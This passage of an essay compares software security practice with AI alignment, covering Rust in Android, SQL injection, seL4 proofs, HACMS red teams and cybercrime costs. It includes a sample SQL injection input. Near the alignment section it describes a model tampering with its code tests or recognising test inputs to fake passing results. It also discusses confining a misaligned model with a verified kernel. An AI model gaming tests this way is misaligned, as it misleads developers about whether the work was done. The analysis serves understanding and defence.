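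These defences still help. An attacker may need one flaw to learn an address and another to overwrite memory, which is partly why recent attacks on phones use several flaws in a row. However, Google (2024) argues that such defences slow software down and leave the flaws in place. The company also spent years finding flaws automatically, and its free fuzzing service helped developers fix more than 8,800 vulnerabilities in 850 open-source projects, according to another Google post from 2024. It now concentrates on preventing flaws, because people keep finding more in code that has been extensively fuzzed.

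### Android's new code and old code

The best evidence that prevention works comes from Android, Google's phone operating system. Around 2019 the Android team began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone. This is a natural experiment, a comparison that arises without researchers assigning the groups.

Some of the new code is in Java and Kotlin, and a growing share is in Rust, which gives programmers the same low-level control as C. Rust's compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of data and rejects code that could use the data after its owner has released it. Rust also checks for overflows as the program runs, so an overflow may crash the program but doesn't let an attacker take it over.

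| | Memory-safety flaws in Android | Share of all Android flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% |
| 2025 | no count given | under 20% |

The counts and shares come from Google (2022), the 2024 post on memory safety, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). Memory flaws' shares of the total make the change look bigger than it was. Dividing each count by its share gives a total of about 293 flaws in 2019, 236 in 2022 and 150 in 2024. Other flaws therefore rose from about 70 in 2019 to 151 in 2022, then fell to 114 in 2024. If they had stayed at 70, memory flaws would still have made up 55% of the total in 2022.

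So for the first three years, increases in other flaws cancelled out more than half of the improvement. But the flaws that went away were more severe. In 2022, memory flaws made up 36% of all flaws but 86% of those Google rated critical, so a memory flaw was about eleven times as likely to be critical as any other flaw ((0.86 ÷ 0.36) ÷ (0.14 ÷ 0.64)). Google's explanation is that a mistake in a permission check usually exposes one particular thing, while an attacker who corrupts a program's memory can often do anything the program can do.

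The rate of memory-safety flaws varies much more between languages than between years. Vander Stoep estimates 0.2 flaws per million lines of Android's Rust code, compared with about 1,000 per million in its C and C++. Google's engineers had found only one such flaw in roughly five million lines of Rust, and they fixed it before release.

Both figures need some adjustment. The Rust rate is based on only one flaw, and if the true rate were 1.1 per million lines, the engineers would still have had about a one in forty chance of finding one flaw or none. The C and C++ figure may be too high for typical code. Google gave a similar density in 2022 for "many" components, such as those for media and Bluetooth, but the figure is about thirty times the 33 reported flaws per million lines that Ozment and Schechter found in new OpenBSD code. Even if we take 1.1 for Rust and 33 for C, Rust's rate is thirty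 times lower. People have also had less time to find flaws in Rust code because it is younger, but that would probably account for a factor of two or three at most.

About 4% of the five million lines of Rust code, or 200,000 lines, are in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things the compiler cannot check. If those lines had memory flaws at the rate Google estimates for C and C++, they would contain about 200.

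The one flaw found was a buffer overflow in unsafe code for reading images. Android's memory allocator, which hands out memory to programs, puts unusable gaps around large blocks. The overflow ran into a gap and caused a crash, so an attacker couldn't have exploited it on phones with that allocator. An older defence protected users where the new one didn't apply.

### How quickly flaws in old code run out

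Most of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024, so it may seem odd that memory flaws had fallen by more than four fifths. Google's explanation is that flaws decay, in the way that Rescorla had looked for. The share left after t years is

e^(−t/λ)

where λ is the average lifetime of a flaw. With the 1,501-day average from Alexopoulos and colleagues, 30% of flaws are left after five years, so five-year-old code has 3.4 times fewer than new code. With the 2.5 years that Google uses for its own software, 14% are left, and old code has 7.4 times fewer. Most flaws are therefore in recent code, and a team can prevent most future flaws without rewriting anything old. In Google's simulation, memory flaws fell sharply even while the amount of unsafe code was still growing.

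We can compare this explanation with what happened. Suppose Android's programmers had stopped adding memory flaws completely in 2019, and the number that people found each year then fell in proportion to the number left:

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's counts | 223 | 85 | 36 |
| Predicted if flaws last 2.5 years on average | 223 | 67 | 30 |
| Predicted if flaws last 1,501 days on average | 223 | 108 | 66 |

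The real decline was almost as fast as the first prediction and much faster than the second. That is suspiciously fast, because programmers were still adding memory flaws. Google's own developers were still adding far more C++ than Rust in 2022. Either Android's flaws don't last as long as Google assumes, or something other than the change of language helped. Google also noticed that the results were better than its simulation predicted, and suggests that its work to improve the old code may be the reason.

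Those efforts included introducing the hardened memory allocator and three tools for detecting memory errors on real phones, and doing more fuzzing of existing code, all over the same period. Google argues that these can't explain most of the change because other projects adopted the same technologies without a major shift in the kinds of flaws they had. This is reasonable, but an informal comparison with unnamed projects is weaker evidence than a proper control group. The density figures for Rust are better evidence that the language matters, because new C++ code in Android benefited from the same tools.

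Like the earlier lifetime estimates, the decay covers only flaws that people are able to find. AI searches of old C and C++ code could therefore raise Android's share of memory flaws again, even if new code is no worse. The number of flaws fixed each month has already become erratic. Google's update fixed 25 in October 2026 (Arghire, 2026, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*) and over 200 in November (Arghire, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*).

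### The parts of the phone that didn't change

A phone also runs code that Google doesn't write. Help Net Security's *Android's March 2026 security patch fixes over 100 flaws* (2026) attributes about 50 of that month's flaws to companies that make chips and other components. The only flaw that attackers appeared to be using was in a display component from one of them, Qualcomm.

The modem, which connects the phone to the mobile network, is a particular problem because it runs its own operating system, usually written in C and C++, and Android's defences don't protect it. Jacobs reports in *Google adds Rust to Pixel 10 modem to block attacks* that Google's researchers had taken control of a Pixel phone's modem over the internet and catalogued more than two dozen flaws in modems of that type. After those flaws were fixed, attackers could still reach the same complicated code.

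Nobody expects to rewrite all of a modem's software soon, since vendors have built it up over decades and treat much of it as a trade secret. Programs in most older memory-safe languages also pause occasionally to free unused memory, and a modem can't tolerate those pauses. Google replaced one exposed part, the code that reads replies from DNS (the internet's address directory), with an existing Rust library, which added 371 kilobytes. The change prevents memory corruption in that part but not in the rest of the modem.

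### Two web flaws with known cures

A cure can be complete and still fail to remove a class, as the history of SQL injection shows. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a program looks up a customer by pasting whatever the user types between quotation marks in a command:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'Anna'`

An attacker types `' OR '1'='1` instead of a name. The first quotation mark ends the name early, and the rest becomes part of the command. The command now selects every customer whose name is blank or for whom 1 equals 1, which is all of them.

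The cure is to send the command and the name separately. The program first gives the database a command with a placeholder where the name should go, and then supplies the name. The database has already worked out what the command means, so it treats anything in the placeholder as a name, including quotation marks. (Most databases don't allow placeholders for things like the name of a table, so there the programmer has to choose from a fixed list.)

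Databases have for decades let programmers send commands separately from user input, which prevents SQL injection. Yet in 2023 a criminal group used an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal data from more than two thousand organisations. Programmers know the cause and the fix, but most languages still let them build a command by joining user input to it as text. This is often the most obvious method, and it works in ordinary tests. The fix protects a program only if its programmers remember to use it every time.

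Google dealt with this problem for cross-site scripting by changing the interface that programmers use to build pages. In an ordinary web program, user input and finished page content are both plain text, so a programmer can put one where the other belongs. Google made them different types of data. The function that adds material to a page accepts only the "safe" type, and only a small set of reviewed functions, which do the encoding, can produce that type. A programmer who forgets to encode a user's text gets an error before the program runs.

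Google counts cross-site scripting among the classes it has eliminated this way. Google is describing its own work, but the mechanism gives a good reason to believe that the flaw became rare where the rule applies. Elsewhere it remains common, with more than 8,000 CVE records in 2025. Programmers at Google and elsewhere had the same knowledge, and the main difference was that Google's tools rejected the mistake.

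A writer on the blog Noncombatant takes a similar view of software engineering as a whole, arguing that engineers have learned techniques that definitely work, and learned them quickly for such a young profession, but have too often ignored them.

### Can a language make bad programs hard to write?

In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral says there will never be a programming language in which it is even slightly difficult to write bad programs. This closely follows an "axiom" that Lawrence Flon, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, published in 1975. *Comments on "C"* (Cole, 2016) reproduces Flon's note, in which he uses "bad" very broadly, to include programs with too many nested blocks and procedures that are hard to modify. Flon concluded that removing features from a language would not turn poorly trained people into good programmers, and that researchers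 should work on teaching them.

In Flon's sense the axiom is still true. A Rust program can be unreadable, or let any customer see any other customer's bank balance, and still compile. But Coral is discussing security, and for memory flaws the claim looks wrong. Rust makes it hard to write one kind of bad program by accident, and this improvement didn't require better programmers. Vander Stoep notes that many of Google's engineers work in both Rust and C++.

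The benefit of removing a class of flaw depends on how much of the security problem that class accounts for. Sutter, an expert on C++, points out that only three of the top ten entries in a 2025 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses concern language safety; others include SQL injection and cross-site scripting. *Improving C++* (Schneier 2024) quotes him as saying that C++ itself could achieve a 98% improvement in its four most common problem areas, but that people who focus only on languages may be "fighting yesterday's war". On Anderson's model, halving the number of flaws, as Android roughly did between 2019 and 2024, only doubles the hours that an attacker needs. The reduction doesn't make Android secure, although the model understates its benefit because memory flaws are much more useful to attackers than other flaws.

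Coral makes a second claim, that no method will ever make insecure software inherently slower to write than secure software. Android's records give some evidence against this:

- Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of a similar size.
- They spent about 25% less time in review.
- For medium and large changes, engineers had to undo Rust changes about a quarter as often.

These figures leave out the time programmers spent writing the code. The C++ changes may also have gone into older and more tangled parts of the system, which are harder to change. Still, the figures contradict the idea that security must always take extra time. Even careless programmers who skip reviews and tests can't skip Rust's compiler. To get round its checks, they have to deliberately use an unsafe block, which reviewers can see.

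We can learn much less from this evidence about the case that interests Yudkowsky, a new kind of system whose ways of failing nobody yet understands. Rust's designers had decades of overflows to learn from, and Android's engineers didn't have to invent memory safety. Coral's estimate of 50% more development time, by contrast, was for a project that would have to invent its own best practices.

### What alignment has and lacks

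To remove a class of flaw, engineers had to know its cause and have a rule excluding that cause that a machine could check. They also needed a way to apply the rule so that nobody could forget it, and enough developers willing to accept it.

| | Memory flaws in Android | SQL injection | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known cause | Code reaches memory it shouldn't touch | The database reads a user's text as a command | Known for some failures |
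| Checkable rule | Yes, except in unsafe code | Yes | Only for narrow parts of the problem |
| Place to enforce it | The compiler | The database library, though most libraries still accept commands that programmers paste together | Training, and the software around a model |
| Adoption | Most new platform code, much less in modems and chips | Incomplete after decades | Relatively few developers to persuade |

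Developers know why the model in the earlier example learns to tamper with the tests for its code. They can keep the tests where the model has no permission to change them, and an ordinary computer can enforce that rule, so this tampering should disappear. But the model could still write code that recognises the test inputs and gives the expected answers without solving the problem. To exclude that, developers would need a rule that separates code that does what they wanted from code that only appears to, which is hard because most of what they wanted is unwritten.

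MIRI's dialogue suggests a broader rule, that an AI system should use only methods its operator has approved, instead of any method that isn't forbidden. Like the earlier fixes, this removes the cause instead of filtering attacks, and developers could build the rule into the software around a model. For instance, if the software lets the model read files but not send email, nobody has to predict every harmful email it might send. The rule limits what a misaligned model can do without changing what it is trying to do, and a model with a long list of approved methods may find harmful ways to combine them.

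Elspood doubts that alignment researchers will accept restrictions like the ones that ended buffer overflows in web applications. Adoption may be easier for AI than for software, though. Millions of programmers can write an SQL injection flaw, but only a few companies train the most capable models, so far fewer people would have to adopt a rule that worked. Competition could still stop these companies from adopting it, particularly if it made their models less useful. Rust, by contrast, spread through Android partly because it saved the engineers time.

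Alignment mainly lacks an exact rule to enforce. For memory safety, engineers could say exactly what a program must never do, whatever its purpose. Nobody has an equally exact rule for trained models that covers misalignment in general, let alone a way to check a model's weights against it.

Elspood thinks long lists of failures are worth making even though they are useless as a defence, because one more example may finally show people the cause. Whether alignment researchers can learn this way depends on how closely the failures of weaker models, which people can study and survive, resemble those of much more capable ones.

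## Proofs of security and the assumptions they rest on

Testing covers only some of a program's inputs, a tiny share in Yudkowsky's kilobyte example, but a proof can cover all of them. Formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification, is the closest thing in software to the positive argument for safety that defenders need.

### What a proof about a program contains

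The specification defines mathematically what the program may do. A model of the machine describes what each instruction does to memory. The proof is an argument that any program following those instructions on that machine will meet the specification, and separate software checks every step.

The CS 161 function whose length check lets −1 through is an example. Suppose its specification is that it never writes outside its eight-byte buffer. An engineer has to prove that the copying command writes at most eight bytes for every length n that passes the check (n ≤ 8). The proof fails at n = −1, because the command reads −1 as about four billion. If the engineer adds a second check, n ≥ 0, only the whole numbers from 0 to 8 pass and the proof succeeds.

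The engineer didn't have to think of the attack in advance, but the machine model had to describe how the command treats negative numbers. If the model had left this out, the engineer could have "proved" the faulty function safe.

### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a flaw in it can undo every other protection. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a kernel kept small enough to verify, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, puts the verified part at 7,500 lines of C and the proof at 200,000 lines, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code.

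The top layer of the proof is a specification of what the kernel does in response to each request, but not how. The middle layer is a more detailed design, and the bottom layer is the C code. The researchers proved that whenever the C code takes a step, the design can take a matching step, and that the specification can likewise match each step of the design. Anyone checking whether the kernel has a certain property can therefore usually study the specification instead of the C code.

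Much of the work went into proving more than 150 invariants, which are facts that must stay true whatever the kernel does. One of them is that if an object in memory refers to a second object, the kernel can find the first from the second. The kernel relies on this to remove every reference to an object before deleting it. Proving an invariant means showing that no kernel operation breaks it.

The proof does not assume that the programs running on the kernel behave well. In the model, they can do anything to the memory they are allowed to change, so the result covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. This makes it the kind of "for all" claim that Payer says defenders have to establish.

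Verification also found 144 defects in the C code, beyond the 16 that student projects and work on a port to another processor had found before verification began in earnest. This supports premise 2 of the alignment argument, that ordinary testing misses many failures, although the code was new and nobody had yet tested it as thoroughly as a finished product.

Klein and colleagues acknowledge a cynic's complaint that a proved program has exactly the same bugs as its specification. They answer that the specification is easier for people to check than the C code, because it uses simpler concepts and is a third of the size when both are in the same notation. They still had to make about 300 changes to the specification during the first stage of the proof, some for convenience and others to fix mistakes.

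### What the seL4 proofs assume

The project has since extended its proofs. In some configurations they now cover the machine code that the processor runs, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. They also show that one program can't change another's data, block its access to resources or read its secrets without permission. These guarantees don't apply to every version of the kernel, and they depend on assumptions that seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists. The main ones are:

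- The remaining assembly code is correct, which is about 340 lines on ARM processors.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a proper initial state.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can write to memory directly don't overwrite the kernel.
- For the secrecy proof only, the model includes every channel through which the hardware could leak information. The project says it knows this is false.

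According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional defect in the kernel's verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. The project has found small defects in every class of the kernel's unverified code.

At the rate cited earlier for well-written code, the kernel's roughly 10,000 verified lines would contain 30 to 60 defects of all kinds. The project reports zero, which is a very good result even allowing for its reporting on its own work. The absence of security flaws alone would not be remarkable, because at the densities used earlier for ordinary software, 13 to 60 security flaws per million lines, a kernel of this size would contain fewer than one.

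### Red teams against a proved helicopter

DARPA tested seL4 against attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The main target was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. At the start, a red team broke into the helicopter's original software within an hour, according to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018). The attackers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they liked.

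Engineers then divided up the software on the mission computer, which communicates with the ground and handles the camera. They put seL4 underneath, rewrote critical parts in a memory-safe language and left the camera software in an isolated compartment running ordinary Linux. The red team had the source code, the design documents and the results of the engineers' own analysis.

DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the red team spent six weeks attacking the new version and failed. DARPA then gave the attackers control of the camera compartment, as if they had already broken into it, and they couldn't get out. In February 2017 they attacked again while the helicopter was flying with two test pilots aboard, and they could disrupt the camera but not the flight.

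This is the clearest exception so far to premise 3, that skilled people who search for a flaw usually find one. It is less clear how much the proof contributed. The engineers changed the architecture, the programming language and the kernel together, and nobody tested the new architecture on an unproved kernel. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* says that most of the software on the vehicles had no such proof, and that the security argument for the whole system was still informal. The camera test is the most informative about seL4, because the attackers already controlled a program on the same computer and the kernel confined them.

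Six weeks is also a short time, given that RAND's exploit developers took a median of 22 days just to turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. DARPA did bring the programme's smaller test vehicle, a quadcopter, to the hacking conference DEF CON in August 2021. Gernot (2021), announcing the result for the seL4 team, wrote that the attackers lost "comprehensively", but didn't say how many tried or for how long. DARPA (2025) says nobody has yet hacked the helicopter.

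The engineers chose a threat model they could defend against. They excluded radio jamming, because anyone can jam a radio link. They also assumed that every command from an authorised user was legitimate, even one that would crash the aircraft.

### Bugs at the edges of proofs

A study of compilers gives a better comparison between proved and ordinary software, because the researchers tested both in the same way. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, and if one compiler's version gave a different answer from the others, that compiler probably had a bug.

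"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes 325 bugs reported to 11 development teams over three years, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently translated others incorrectly. One of them was CompCert, which has a proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning.

The proof didn't cover CompCert's front end, the part that first reads the program, and the researchers found six wrong translations there. Two more bugs arose because the model of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432, but the instruction had only 16 bits for the number, enough for values down to −32,768. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end, and testing the next version for six years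 of processor time revealed no wrong translations.

That is strong evidence for the proved part, since at least 49 of the GCC bugs and 75 of the LLVM bugs were in the middle stages of translation, where CompCert had none. But the programs the tool generated left out some features of C, such as text strings and decimal arithmetic.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three research prototypes with proofs of correctness: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each lets several computers keep copies of the same data, which is hard to get right when machines crash and messages go missing. The researchers read the code and specifications, and ran tests that interfered with the network and the files.

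"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reported 16 bugs across three systems, IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi. Eleven were in the thin layer of code that connects the verified code to the operating system and network, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications. One of the tool bugs could lead IronFleet's checker to accept an incorrect program. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its connecting code sent messages by a method that can lose or repeat them. In Verdi, a client could put a line break and a second command inside the name of an item, and the server would carry out the second command, which is the same mistake as in SQL injection.

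| Proved system | Search | Found in the proved part | Found elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | More than 15 years of tests and use | No functional defects | Small defects in every class of unverified code |
| CompCert | Random programs, including six processor-years on the later version | No wrong translations | Six bugs in the front end, two from the processor model |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | More than eight months of reading and testing | No errors in the protocols | 16 bugs |

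An attacker can exploit a flaw outside the proof, so a system with a flawless core can still be easy to break. But the proof leaves defenders much less to search. In the three distributed systems, the faulty connecting code, tools and specifications usually came to a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for these parts that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They designed it after finding those bugs, so it may do worse on new ones.

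### Spectre and Meltdown

The bugs in those studies were in particular programs. In January 2018, researchers disclosed two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, that exploited the way processors themselves work. One form of Spectre can attack a line like this, where `i` comes from the attacker:

`if (i < length) y = table[data[i] * 4096];`

The programmer has checked the length correctly. But fetching `length` from memory can be slow, so the processor predicts the result of the check and keeps executing. The attacker first supplies several valid values, so that the processor predicts the check will pass, and then supplies a value that is far too large. The processor reads a secret byte from beyond the end of `data` and loads a part of `table` that depends on that byte.

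When the guess turns out to be wrong, the processor discards the results, but the part of `table` that it loaded stays in the cache, a small, fast memory. The attacker measures how long it takes to read each of the 256 possible parts, and the fastest one reveals the secret byte. Meltdown used a related weakness to let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory on many processors.

In the usual mathematical model of a processor, the program checks `i`, finds it too large and never reads the secret. A proof that the program never reads past the end of `data` is still valid, but only for an idealised processor that doesn't guess. The attacks didn't refute seL4's secrecy proof, because it explicitly excludes leaks through timing. But they mattered to anyone who had taken "proved" to mean that secrets couldn't get out.

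Processors had been guessing in this way for about two decades. Defenders can respond by improving the model. For example, Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes work on proving that the kernel blocks timing leaks between programs. One reader of elspood's post recalled trying, after Spectre and Meltdown, to work out how to prove that software has no such leaks, and making little progress.

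### The price of a proof

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, of which 9 went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse and 11 into the proof specific to seL4. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel to take 8 person-years including the proof, compared with a standard estimate of 4 for an unverified kernel of that size.

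That is twice the work, which is compatible with Coral's "very optimistic" lower bound of 50% more time for robust design, though Coral meant calendar time. Scale is a bigger problem. At 11 person-years for 7,500 lines, verifying the 10.14 million lines of the first OpenBSD version in *Milk or Wine* would take about 15,000 person-years. The true figure could be higher, because every invariant has to hold across all the code. HACMS avoided this work by proving a small kernel correct and using it to confine everything else.

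AI could reduce the work that proofs require, since language models can now write machine-checked proofs. The task suits them unusually well because a proof checker automatically rejects an invalid proof, no matter who or what wrote it. If the proof had taken no human effort, seL4 would have needed only the 2.2 person-years for the kernel and about four months for the specification, which is less than the estimate for a kernel with no proof.

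It is a limiting case, not a measured saving. The researchers found many mistakes in their design by trying to prove it correct, and somebody still had to decide whether to change the code or the specification. Proofs that took less work would probably have helped with the eleven bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in connecting code, because developers could have verified more of it, but would not have helped with the two bugs in specifications.

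### Could anyone prove that an AI system is safe?

elspood's *Security Mindset* has a section titled "Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible". "Provably Impossible" refers to the halting problem, a result in computer science that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. It follows that no program can correctly sort all software into secure and insecure.

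A commenter objected that engineers don't need such a program. They can use a checker that approves some programs, rejects others and otherwise returns "uncertain, please improve it", and developers can write their software so that the checker can approve it. This objection seems correct, and seL4 is an example. Elspood agreed that it could be possible to prove that software has many, perhaps all, of the security properties people want. Elspood could even imagine alignment being solved before software security, but still thought alignment would be much harder because it needs formal descriptions of problems that nobody has thought of yet.

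*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious proposal for using proofs in AI. The plan has the same parts as a software proof, with a model of the world in place of the model of the machine. The world model describes how the AI system's actions affect things outside it. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a promise of no harm.

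The obvious objection is that nobody can write the specification or the world model that a safety proof for AI would need. For seL4, the specification had to describe a few thousand lines of code. The model had to describe parts of one processor, which people had designed and documented, and it still left out timing. A general-purpose AI system affects people, markets and living things, which have no design documents, and nobody has a mathematical definition of harm to put in the specification.

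One reply is that a world model doesn't have to be complete if it is cautious. Where the seL4 researchers didn't know or didn't want to specify what a hardware device would do, they let it do anything within its own part of the machine, so the proof holds whatever the device does there. This approach could work for an AI system that opens and closes valves in a chemical plant, because engineers can list what the valves do and which pressures are dangerous. It would not work for a system that gives medical advice. If the model lets patients and doctors do anything, some of what it allows will be harmful, and the proof will fail however good the advice is.

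One could also prove properties of the software around an AI model instead of the model, whose learned behaviour has no specification. A misaligned model running on seL4 would be in the same position as the helicopter's hijacked camera. The kernel's proof covers every program, so while its assumptions hold, even a system far better than people at finding flaws could not write to memory it has no permission to change. Premise 5's warning about a powerful search therefore applies much less to this narrow kind of safety, although such a system might look for another flaw like Spectre.

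The camera software could still send false data through the one channel it was allowed to use, so the engineers had another program check that data before the helicopter relied on it. An AI system that people consult also has a permitted channel, which is its advice. HACMS treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, and that would include a command the user gave because the AI system recommended it.

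## Loss data and why insecure software has not caused a catastrophe

Almost none of the software in daily use has been proved secure, yet people trust it with their savings and medical records. To judge whether this is reckless, we need to know how much harm insecure software has caused and why it hasn't caused more.

### What cybercrime costs

In 2011 Detica, part of the arms company BAE, estimated for the British government that cybercrime cost the country £27 billion a year, about 1.8% of GDP. Few experts believed Detica's claim that companies lost £21 billion of this through espionage and stolen trade secrets. The Ministry of Defence then asked a group of academics what the evidence supported. One of them was Ross Anderson, who devised the example of Paddy and Brian.

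Anderson, Barton and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, sorted crimes by how much computers had changed them:

| Kind of crime | Example | Cost per citizen per year |
|---|---|---|
| Old crimes that people now commit online | Tax and welfare fraud | A few hundred dollars |
| Old crimes that the internet transformed | Payment card fraud | A few tens of dollars |
| New crimes | Fake antivirus software | A couple of dollars in criminals' earnings |
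| Defence against new crimes, and their side effects | Antivirus software, patching, cleaning infected computers | At least ten times what the criminals earn |

These figures are accurate to an order of magnitude at best. The paper's abstract gives the second row only as "a few" dollars. Anderson and colleagues refused to add up their estimates because some were so rough that any total would mislead. Their table also omits espionage, which made up much of Detica's figure.

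The last row matters most for the argument about alignment. The operators of one network of hijacked computers sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than a billion dollars on keeping spam out. People were paying heavily to keep losses low, so low losses don't show that the flaws were harmless. Anderson and colleagues recommended spending less on antivirus software, which cost about $3.4 billion a year worldwide, and much more on policing cybercrime, which cost about $400 million.

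Much the same team repeated the exercise in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) and reached broadly the same conclusions, although smartphones had replaced PCs and about half of all property crime had moved online. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments. Clayton (2020), a member of both teams, estimated defence spending at about $100 a person.

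In November 2025 the British government published a higher estimate, that significant cyberattacks cost the country about £14.7 billion a year, which is 0.5% of GDP or roughly £210 per resident. This isn't comparable with the academics' figures for new crimes, because it concentrates on attacks that disrupt businesses, and because ransomware (malicious software that locks victims' files until they pay) had become a large industry by then. But it is relevant to anyone who quotes the 2012 figures as proof that cybercrime is trivial.

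### Why survey totals mislead

Companies' estimates of the cost of cybercrime are often far larger. Dark Reading's *Massive Changes to Tech and Platforms, But Cybercrime?* mentions one firm that put the worldwide cost at about $1 trillion for 2019 and another that predicted $6 trillion a year by 2021.

*Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains how one unchecked survey answer can produce a huge estimate of national losses. If researchers ask 1,000 people what they lost last year, and one person claims $50,000 while everyone else says zero, the average loss is $50. Multiplied by 200 million adults, that becomes an estimated national loss of $10 billion.

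Errors like this don't cancel out, because someone who lost nothing can report a huge loss, but nobody can report a loss below zero. In a 2006 survey of identity theft by the US Federal Trade Commission, the researchers threw out two implausible answers. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, roughly tripling it.

Surveys can also miss the largest losses. Florêncio and Herley illustrate this with American wealth. The richest 0.01% of households own about 11% of it, but a survey of 1,000 households has only a one in ten chance of including any of them. Losses from online fraud seem to be even more concentrated than wealth, so even a survey conducted honestly will usually leave out the worst cases. Average losses are therefore an unreliable basis for predicting the size of a catastrophe.

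### The largest single events

In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. It spread far beyond Ukraine and stopped work at the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that the White House put the total damage at about $10 billion.

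The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover hit only one company directly. The carmaker shut down production for about five weeks, and its suppliers lost business too. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades such events, estimated the cost to the UK at £1.9 billion, spread over more than 5,000 organisations.

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update that made its software read memory outside the area it should have. About 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, by Microsoft's count. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurance firm Parametrix put the direct losses of the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. So an ordinary mistake, with no attacker involved, did damage on the same scale as the worst attacks, which counts against treating malice as the only danger.

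Even NotPetya's $10 billion of damage is small compared with that of a natural disaster such as Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico three months later. The US government estimates that Maria caused about $90 billion of damage, and the hurricane also killed thousands of people.

### Why attackers have done so little

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota, had long thought this comparison needed explaining. In *Providing Security With Insecure Systems* (2010), he observed that experts had predicted disaster for decades and software had remained terribly insecure, yet the world had prospered. He likened the absence of catastrophes to the dog that didn't bark in the Sherlock Holmes story.

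**Most attackers need to make a profit.** Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, developed this explanation with Florêncio. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open their bank account, but that finding out a million dogs' names costs far more than the information is worth. Some invented numbers show the difference between this and ordinary spam:

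| Attack on a million people | Cost per person | Successes | Gain from each | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent email | $0.0001 | 100 | $20 | $1,900 profit |
| Guessing passwords from dogs' names | $1 | 1,000 | $500 | $500,000 loss |

The second attack succeeds ten times as often and earns 25 times as much per success, but it would still bankrupt the attacker. Its cost grows with each person attacked, whereas emailing one more person costs almost nothing.

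An attacker who puts a lot of work into each victim has to choose victims carefully. Suppose it takes $1,000 of effort to rob one person, and one person in 50 has $20,000 worth stealing. An attacker who picks people at random takes $400 from each on average, and so loses $600 per robbery. An attacker who knew in advance who had the money would make $19,000 per robbery. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* concludes that such attacks are profitable only if the value is visible and belongs to very few people. A large carmaker that loses money every hour its factory stands still fits this description well.

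Herley's reasoning also explains why attackers ignore nearly all known flaws, but it is about attackers who want money. *Security, Cybercrime and Scale* accepts that defending against every possible attack remains the right approach in "high-assurance settings", where a single failure is unacceptable. Anyone who believes premise 7 of the alignment argument, that the first serious failure may be the last, would put advanced AI in that category.

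**The attackers who could do the most damage have reasons to hold back.** Odlyzko told Communications of the ACM that only well-resourced groups with plenty of time to prepare, mainly governments, could launch a massive cyberattack. Governments have to consider retaliation, and they may lose control of what they release, as happened with Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges and then spread beyond the plant. NotPetya shows that this restraint is unreliable, since its creators released it and most of its famous victims were companies outside the country they were targeting.

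**People notice the damage and undo it.** NotPetya wiped the servers that held the master record of Maersk's network. Maersk kept many copies of that record, but the copies updated one another, and nobody had planned for losing them all at once. According to Greenberg, one copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. Engineers used it to rebuild the network, and the company was largely running again in about two weeks.

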